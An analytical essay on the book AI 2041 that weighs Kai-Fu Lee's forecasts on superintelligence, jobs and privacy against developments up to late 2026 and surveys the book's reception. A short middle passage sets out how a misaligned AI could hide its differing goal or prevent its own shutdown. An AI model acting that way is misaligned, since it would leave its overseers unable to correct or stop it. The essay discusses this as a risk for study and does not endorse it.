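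Keira, a 21-year-old Aboriginal woman who cannot find a stable job in virtual reality, looks after Joanna, a 71-year-old marine ecologist with early Alzheimer's disease. She also walks dogs and hangs out laundry for the neighbours, and gets their points at once. Joanna refuses to confirm Keira's work. Near the end, Joanna admits she was afraid that Keira would leave once she had her points. The person who needs Keira most therefore gives her the lowest score, which is a neater criticism of the system than the bribes and fake conversations other volunteers use to cheat it.

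Some things also stay scarce. Joanna waits months for a gene therapy, and good jobs are so rare that people compete for them with glowing wristbands. Aboriginal volunteers gain points more slowly than others, and Keira suspects that the system favours people who already know how to please. She starts a protest movement, and the government responds by hiring her to help train "a smarter AI" with better goals. This is close to Lee's remedy for the golden elephant, which is a more complex objective function. Chen leaves open whether the new score will be harder to cheat.

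Hernandez objects to the card's spending restrictions, which are meant to stop people from buying alcohol or opioids. Robbins likes Lee's early remedies but thinks they "veer to the fanciful" when he calls for a total financial overhaul. That criticism seems fair. According to Principus' *Kai-Fu Lee*, a reader's notes on the book, Lee expects companies to resist the end of scarcity, but the government in Chen's story gets its scheme through with little visible opposition from them.

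### The argument against superintelligence by 2041

Lee did not expect even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that matches human intelligence in every way, within 20 years. He argues that faster computers alone are not enough to bring about a "singularity", when AI would race past human intelligence. People who expect one assume that exponentially faster computers will make AI exponentially smarter. Researchers had made little progress on creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, counterfactual thinking, emotions and consciousness. Lee and Chen write that these would probably require a dozen more breakthroughs as big as deep learning, and that there had been only one in over sixty years.

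Suppose that breakthroughs come at random, at a steady average rate. One every 60 years gives an average of a third of a breakthrough in 20 years. But Lee dated the one breakthrough to 2012, according to Quartz's *There’s only been one AI breakthrough*, and Google's language-model design of 2017, which he later credited with the sudden speed-up, looks like a second. Two in five years might suggest a rate of about one every five years, or four in 20. The chance of getting enough breakthroughs by 2041 is then:

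| Breakthroughs needed | If one comes every 60 years | If one comes every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 98% |
| 2 | 4% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 57% |
| 12 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

If AI really needs a dozen breakthroughs, Lee is right at either rate. If it needs one or two, his conclusion depends on the rate, and if more computing power and data are enough, it fails. His argument therefore rests on the number twelve, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at it. At least two items on his list, emotions and consciousness, also seem unnecessary, since an AI could outdo people at research, business and war without feeling anything.

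There is a good case for Lee's caution, though. He observes that language models improved noticeably each time their data grew tenfold. If each tenfold increase brings one step of improvement, even a millionfold increase in computing power by 2041 brings only six steps. Exponential growth in computing would then produce steady progress in ability rather than an explosion. Lee also had a practical reason to ignore AGI. Insurers, weapons makers and employers could do great harm with much weaker systems, and someone preparing for a distant superintelligence might neglect those harms.

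But his argument leaves out the danger that people could lose control of a capable system. In 2020 Lee told Project Syndicate that self-driving cars would not suddenly "wake up" and band together. That is true, but an AI does not need consciousness to resist its owners. It needs a goal that differs from theirs, the ability to plan, and some way to act, for example through the internet. If people would switch it off on discovering the difference, plans that hide the difference or prevent the shutdown will achieve its goal better than plans that don't. The AI in "The Golden Elephant" has a badly chosen goal, but Lee does not consider what would happen if it could also foresee and prevent an attempt to change that goal.

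Lee explained to GZERO Media that by "misalignment of interest" he means that internet companies and their users want different things. Aligning a company's interests with those of its users would fix this problem, but the company could still lose control of its AI.

In the 2024 foreword, Lee admits misjudging the pace of change and argues that AI can have a colossal effect on the world economy without AGI, according to Principus. This is a reasonable defence of his forecasts about industry, but not of his forecast about superintelligence, because the pace he misjudged was also evidence of how soon superintelligence might come.

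### What AI could do by the end of 2026

Lee listed reasoning among the things that still needed a breakthrough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October OpenAI posted another model's solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Since the model could work on so many problems, it was plainly not learning them one at a time.

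Lee could reply that mathematics suits AI unusually well. A proof is either right or wrong, so developers can have a computer check millions of attempts and train the model on the results. That gives the model the concrete objective function that Lee said deep learning needs. He could add that people chose the 4,000 problems. But he had said that AI could not reason or think creatively, and it is hard to describe a new argument that disproves a famous conjecture as neither reasoning nor creative thinking.

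Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have made similar progress in ordinary work. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) reported that the best agent reached 2.5 per cent in October 2025. A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for the company's own model, which means clients would still have been unhappy with more than half of the projects.

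The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Companies' own accounts are mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of its code changes.

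Superintelligence could arrive ten years later than these forecasters expect and still come before 2041. Lee's forecast can now be right only if AI progress stalls for a long time or some human ability proves much harder for AI than reasoning did.

### Lee changes his mind about jobs

On 2 December 2026 Lee said that his 2019 estimate of 40 per cent had become "very conservative", because language models and agents had developed faster than he predicted. In *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, Ganglani (2026) reports that Lee named analysis, brainstorming and strategy as the work most at risk, along with much of the work of carrying out plans. In 2021 he had told displaced workers to retrain for jobs involving creativity, strategic thinking and analysis. Workers who followed that advice did worse than those who became nurses, because they had retrained for jobs that AI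 also threatened, a risk he had warned about.

In August 2026 Lee said that AI was better than people at "left brain" work but still had no "right brain", which he associates with empathy, taste and foresight (Eastmoney, *李开复：AI时代 人的优势在“右脑” 做出数据不能预测的事情*, 2026). His examples were the iPhone, reusable rockets and ChatGPT, which nobody could have decided to try on the basis of data. The line between strategy and foresight is unclear, so if an AI proposed a successful new product, Lee could call that strategy and still claim that AI lacks foresight.

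His advice on manual work is easier to test. He recommends open-ended jobs such as plumbing over closed ones such as assembly-line work, because every home has different pipes and faults. He expects such jobs to be relatively safe for another five to ten years. Of the three limits he named in 2021, dexterity has held up best.

Above all, Lee recommends work based on human relationships. In Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), he argues that people will entrust their children only to another person. This argument is stronger than the one in the book because it would hold even if AI became better at the work. In 2021, Lee told a story about a robot in a home for the elderly. Residents used its customer-service button more than anything else because they wanted someone to talk to. But that robot could not hold much of a conversation, and people's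 preferences may change now that AI can.

In December he added that AI cannot be held accountable, so every important task needs a person who is responsible for it. He called taking that responsibility the most important job in a company. The job may be rare, since in the same interview he imagined a company adding 10,000 AI workers.

So far, the evidence on jobs looks very different from the evidence on capability. If the losses in Lee's 2019 forecast were spread evenly over 15 years, nearly one job in five would have gone by the end of 2026. But only a quarter of US businesses used AI at all, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. These figures measure use and profit rather than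 lost jobs, but they are hard to reconcile with job losses on that scale. Lee raised his forecast because of what AI can do, although employers had not yet made most of the job cuts he had predicted.

He may still be right, since companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology. The McKinsey Global Institute expects a slower change, Ganglani reports, and estimates that the United States will lose about 36 million jobs by 2035 and gain about 41 million. The loss is a little over a fifth of the country's roughly 160 million jobs, about half the share that Lee forecast for the world in 2019. But about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only about one displaced worker in seven will have a smooth path to a new job. Synchia would therefore have many clients even if the total number of jobs grew.

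## The book's optimism and its reception in English and Chinese

Despite the job losses that Lee forecast, he and Chen set out to write a hopeful book. In The Wire China's *Chen Qiufan on Science Fiction as a Weapon of Storytelling* (2022), Chen recalls that they chose a positive tone when they began planning it, because they thought people urgently needed to see technology as a way of dealing with problems such as climate change and the pandemic. Chen told Fast Company, though, that their biggest argument was over tone.

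Chen complained that AI and robots were always portrayed as dystopian, as in *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and that this gave a mass audience a false picture. He hoped a more realistic portrayal would encourage young people to go into AI research. *2001* is nevertheless his favourite film, and in his own first published story, "The Bait" (1997), aliens give people advanced technology and enslave them through consumerism.

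According to Parsons, Lee worried that too much negativity could start a downward spiral and make bad outcomes come true. Fear could keep talented people and public money away from AI, so that the medicines and safety tools that might have justified the technology never arrived. But a warning can also prevent the harm it predicts, as when programmers repaired computers before the year 2000 because people expected a disaster. Lee and Chen relied on the same effect in "Quantum Genocide", a deliberately dark exception to the book's optimism.

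Lifeboat Foundation's *AI's Threats to Jobs and Human Happiness Are Very Real* (2022) places the book in a movement of people in the field who feared that talk of AI as an existential risk was turning the public against the technology, and who responded with more hopeful stories. If an author picks the mood first, a hopeful story is no more accurate than a frightening one. Chen's happier endings are therefore not evidence that things will go well, and Lee had to make that case in his essays.

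### Circuit breakers, antivirus software and privacy

In his Time excerpt, Lee argues that technology is often the most effective cure for the problems it causes. His examples are antivirus software and the circuit breaker, which he credits with preventing electrocution. He also wants regulation and better incentives for companies, and is confident that the combination will deal with AI's risks as it did with the risks of "every other technology tidal wave".

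The history of electrical safety supports Lee more strongly than his one-line version suggests. An ordinary household breaker cuts the power when the current exceeds a limit such as 16 amps. This prevents fires, but less than a tenth of an amp through the chest can kill, so a fatal shock may not trip the breaker. Engineers therefore built a second device that compares the outgoing and returning currents. If they differ by about 0.03 amps, the missing current may be passing through a person, and the device disconnects the supply. Many countries now require it in new wiring. The remedy needed both an invention and a law, the combination Lee recommends for AI.

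The circuit breaker also had advantages that remedies for AI often lack. Engineers could measure the danger in amps, but there is no comparable way to measure what the golden elephant did to Nayana and Sahej. Homeowners who pay for a breaker are protected by it, whereas an insurer would have to pay for a safeguard that mainly helped its customers. Breakers also don't have to withstand deliberate evasion. People who make deepfakes look for ways around detectors, and an AI that could foresee being switched off might look for a way to avoid it.

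Antivirus software is a closer match, because it faces opponents who adapt. But it learns largely from malicious programs already found, so somebody usually has to be attacked first. That is tolerable when the first victim loses some files and everyone else gets an update the next day, but much less so if the first attack comes from a swarm of armed drones.

Lee's optimism is most convincing in medicine. When Gardels asked for one of the book's most compelling scenarios, Lee chose health care and began with drug discovery. AI can search possible molecules and suggest candidates, which makes it affordable to look for treatments for rare diseases. Bad suggestions are still a risk, but AI's candidates have to pass the same clinical trials as a chemist's.

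Diagnosis has no such barrier. Lee says a doctor should make the final decision, but he expects doctors to start rubber-stamping the AI's recommendations over the next 20 to 25 years. They might even become afraid to overrule it. As the AI improved, the doctor's review would then gradually stop being a safeguard, without anyone deciding to remove it.

Medical AI also needs private records, and here Lee puts his hopes in "privacy computing", a group of methods for training AI on data that its owner cannot see. In federated learning, a central server sends a copy of the model to each hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients and returns only the changed weights, which the server averages, giving larger hospitals more influence:

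new *w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + …) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …)

Here *n*₁ is the number of records at the first hospital and *w*₁ is the weight it sends back. If a hospital with 900 records returns 0.50 and one with 100 returns 0.70, the new weight is 0.52.

The records stay where they are, but the weights can reveal them. Suppose the model is *wx* + *b*, and a clinic trains it on one patient whose blood-test result is *x*. If the prediction is wrong by *e*, the correction to *w* is proportional to *e* × *x* and the correction to *b* is proportional to *e*. The server can divide the first correction by the second to get *x*. Training on many patients at once makes individual results harder to recover. Engineers can also add random noise to hide individuals, though this makes the model less accurate.

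A second method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer do calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, suppose a clinic hides 5 and 8 by adding the secret numbers 40 and 70. A stranger can add the results, 45 and 78, to get 123. The clinic then subtracts 110, the sum of the secret numbers, to get the right answer, 13. Neural networks also need multiplication, which is much slower this way, and Lee wrote in 2021 that the method did not yet work for deep learning. The third method decrypts the data only inside a protected chip, so patients have to trust the chip's maker. Lee admitted that all three methods had technical problems but expected significant progress within 20 years.

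He also accepts that large internet firms are unlikely to make their targeting less accurate, because that would cost them money. He suggests that investors find ways to reward long-term benefits to users, such as knowledge or happiness, and that watchdogs track complaints about fake news and bias on public dashboards. But complaints are a poor measure. A woman cannot complain about a job advertisement that an algorithm never showed her. Tracking complaints would also give companies a simple objective function, which they could optimize by hiding the complaint form.

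When Lee appeals to earlier technologies, he also leaves out how long the remedies took. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and doctors warned about it almost at once. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, two months before the book came out. Three generations of children breathed the lead before the world solved the problem.

### Reviews in English

The English-language reviewers liked Lee's explanations more than Chen's storytelling. Wolfe is generally sceptical of books that combine science fiction with factual essays, but he enjoyed this one and found Lee a lively science writer. Robbins compares Lee's introductions to the host's remarks before each episode of *The Twilight Zone*, and thinks even a complete beginner could follow Lee on deep learning or blockchains.

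Both complain that Chen explains too much. Robbins cites a line from "Twin Sparrows", in which virtual reality helps a boy called Silver Sparrow "understand the diversity of human experience at a cognitive level". The reader never sees what he understood. Wolfe finds that Chen's scenarios sometimes turn into exposition that could almost have come from Lee's essays. The book's design encouraged this, because Chen had to work a list of technologies into each plot, and Lee then explained them again a few pages later.

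The characters make up for many of the book's flaws. Robbins likes their range, which includes a gay Nigerian and an autistic boy, and thinks the stories create enough empathy to make readers care about the subject. Wolfe considers "Dreaming of Plenitude" one of the best stories, entirely because of Keira and Joanna.

Hernandez, in the magazine Blood Knife, accuses Lee and Chen Qiufan of promoting AI rather than examining it, and of dismissing a possible new caste system as a worst case for countries that fall behind. His best evidence is that many of the plots would suit a dystopia. In his summary of "My Haunting Idol", a fan summons a murdered pop star's ghost to help solve the crime, but the star was only ever a character on a server. Chen (2025), in *人工智能时代的科幻创作* ("Science Fiction Writing in the Age of AI"), reads the same story quite differently, saying that it combines the Shinto idea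 that all things have spirits with AI agents, and imagines a new business model for pop idols.

Ordinary readers were similarly divided. Chen told The Wire China that some called the book the darkest thing they had ever read and others found it bright. Both reactions are reasonable, and Keira's new job at the end of "Dreaming of Plenitude" could prompt either.

Zhao (2022), a teacher in Shenzhen who reviewed the English edition for the Hong Kong Review of Books, likes how the same technology does both harm and good in the stories. In "The Golden Elephant", AI has strengthened caste prejudice, and Sahej tries to use it to undo that prejudice. In "Contactless Love", the authorities in a future Shanghai enforce pandemic rules with AI, and residents use AI to escape the harshest of them. Zhao wrote soon after Shanghai's lockdown of spring 2022 and calls the story somewhat prophetic, although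 Chinese cities had used health-code apps since 2020. He sees the collection as a product of the pandemic that expresses a wish for technology to rescue the world, and he wonders whether this is only wishful thinking.

The publisher, Penguin Random House, advertises *AI 2041* as a book of the year in the Financial Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. These selections don't show what the book's admirers at those newspapers liked about it or what reservations they had.

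### Tyrants and AI powers

Robbins makes a political objection that affects Lee's whole argument. In the essays, Lee warns about deepfakes, privacy, inequality and killing machines, but Robbins finds nothing about corrupt and self-serving rulers with powerful AI. He calls that prospect "unimaginable, or at least unspeakable". Robbins was writing in Shenzhen, and since 2015 a Chinese surveillance programme called Sharp Eyes had helped to fill the country's cities with face-recognition cameras.

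Lee's remedies are weakest against such a ruler. Regulation works only if the government wants to prevent the abuse. Federated learning keeps patients' records from the company that trains the AI, but a government can order the hospitals to hand them over.

"Isle of Happiness" comes close to this problem. Li (2023), in *与人工智能聊天时，我们聊些什么* ("What We Talk About When We Chat with AI"), a feature in Qingdao Daily, describes the book's "trusted AI", which acts as a gatekeeper for personal data. If a map app asks for someone's location or a shopping site asks for a home address, the gatekeeper decides whether the service is worth the risk. In the story, an enlightened Middle Eastern crown prince uses it to encrypt the data on his island. This protects the residents well from outside companies, but they have no guarantee that the prince's successor will be enlightened too.

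Chen was franker in an interview than in the book. The Wire China asked him what could be done about governments that misuse AI, and mentioned the tracking and detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. He said nothing specific about Xinjiang and replied that the whole world had the same problem. He added that governments were gaining control over private data, and that emergencies such as the pandemic pushed people to give up their rights. He expected war, extremism and ultimately "the doom of human civilization" unless someone invented an alternative to capitalism and the modern state. He also supported China's new rules for technology companies. He thought they would protect ordinary people, whose data companies had been collecting with little restraint.

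His later writing focuses more on powerful countries dominating weaker ones. In his 2025 article, Chen warns of "data colonisation" and "algorithmic imperialism". He writes that English made up more than 90 per cent of the training data for GPT models and Chinese less than 3 per cent. As a result, an AI writing a conversation between Chinese relatives may make them behave like Western individualists. He wants Chinese science fiction to win "narrative sovereignty", the power to describe the technological future in its own terms. In an essay for Science and Technology Daily (2025), he presents *AI 2041* as part of this effort because it explores geopolitics and power and argues against governing technology by a single set of values.

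The imbalance in the data is a problem, but correcting it would not answer Robbins. An AI with an excellent knowledge of Chinese culture could serve a Chinese tyrant better than an AI without it. Lee also avoided the subject when he discussed international rivalry with Gardels. He worried that the United States and China would develop technologies that could not work together, although he thought competition would bring both countries more research money, as Sputnik had done in the space race.

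### The Chinese editions

Although Chen wrote in Chinese, the English edition came out first. He explained to Qu and Liu (2023), in *Sci-Fi Luminary Chen Qiufan on AI and Chinese Literature Abroad*, that he and Lee had aimed at the world market from the start. Zhejiang People's Publishing House published the mainland edition in 2022 as *AI未来进行式*, roughly "AI in the Future Continuous". According to Li, its stories take place in 2042, still 20 years after publication. The first story is titled *一叶知命*, roughly "Reading Fate from a Leaf", which draws attention to Nayana's fortune-telling app instead of the elephant in the English title. Without a full comparison of the texts, it is unclear whether the mainland edition also changed politically or socially sensitive material, such as the video that Igbo Glory uses to blackmail Amaka.

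The Taiwan edition, from Commonwealth Publishing, is called *AI 2041：預見10個未來新世界* ("Foreseeing Ten New Worlds of the Future") and keeps the original year. The publisher's description lists harms ranging from biased algorithms to lost jobs, and attributes them to malicious or careless use of AI. That doesn't fit job losses very well, since an employer can replace workers carefully and without malice. The description also includes praise from Liu Cixin, China's best-known science-fiction writer, for the book's combination of imagination and technical argument.

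Evidence about how Chinese readers received the book is thin. Liu's words are an endorsement chosen by a publisher, and both editions lack substantial independent reviews and dependable reader ratings. Li's article is friendly, but it covers many books about AI. It was written in February 2023, when ChatGPT was being widely discussed, so Li was drawn to the passages on GPT-3. In one, a reporter asks GPT-3 how Elon Musk could make sure of winning a US presidential election, and the reply is to manipulate the media. Li also reports that Lee predicted about 80 per cent of the book's scenes would come true, which is a looser claim than Lee's own rule.

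The book did well abroad for translated Chinese fiction. Chen told Qu and Liu that it had sold more than 100,000 copies worldwide by November 2023, with rights sold in over 20 languages, whereas most translated Chinese literature sells a few hundred to a few thousand copies. Lee was already a bestselling author, which must have helped. The book also won the German Business Book Prize in 2022.

By then Chen thought AI was advancing surprisingly fast compared with their predictions, which he described as rational, linear projections. He had also been using it to write fiction since 2017. Hernandez recounts that a story Chen wrote with an AI won a literary magazine's competition in 2019, beating the Nobel laureate Mo Yan, though one of the judges was also an AI. For a later story, *神笔* ("The Magic Brush"), Chen asked an AI for ideas about the trouble algorithms might cause for future writers.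 It gave him 15 outlines, one of which inspired the story's structure. Chen still regards the final artistic judgment as the writer's job, but he now calls AI a collaborator in creative work. Lee had put creativity first among the abilities AI would lack in 2041.
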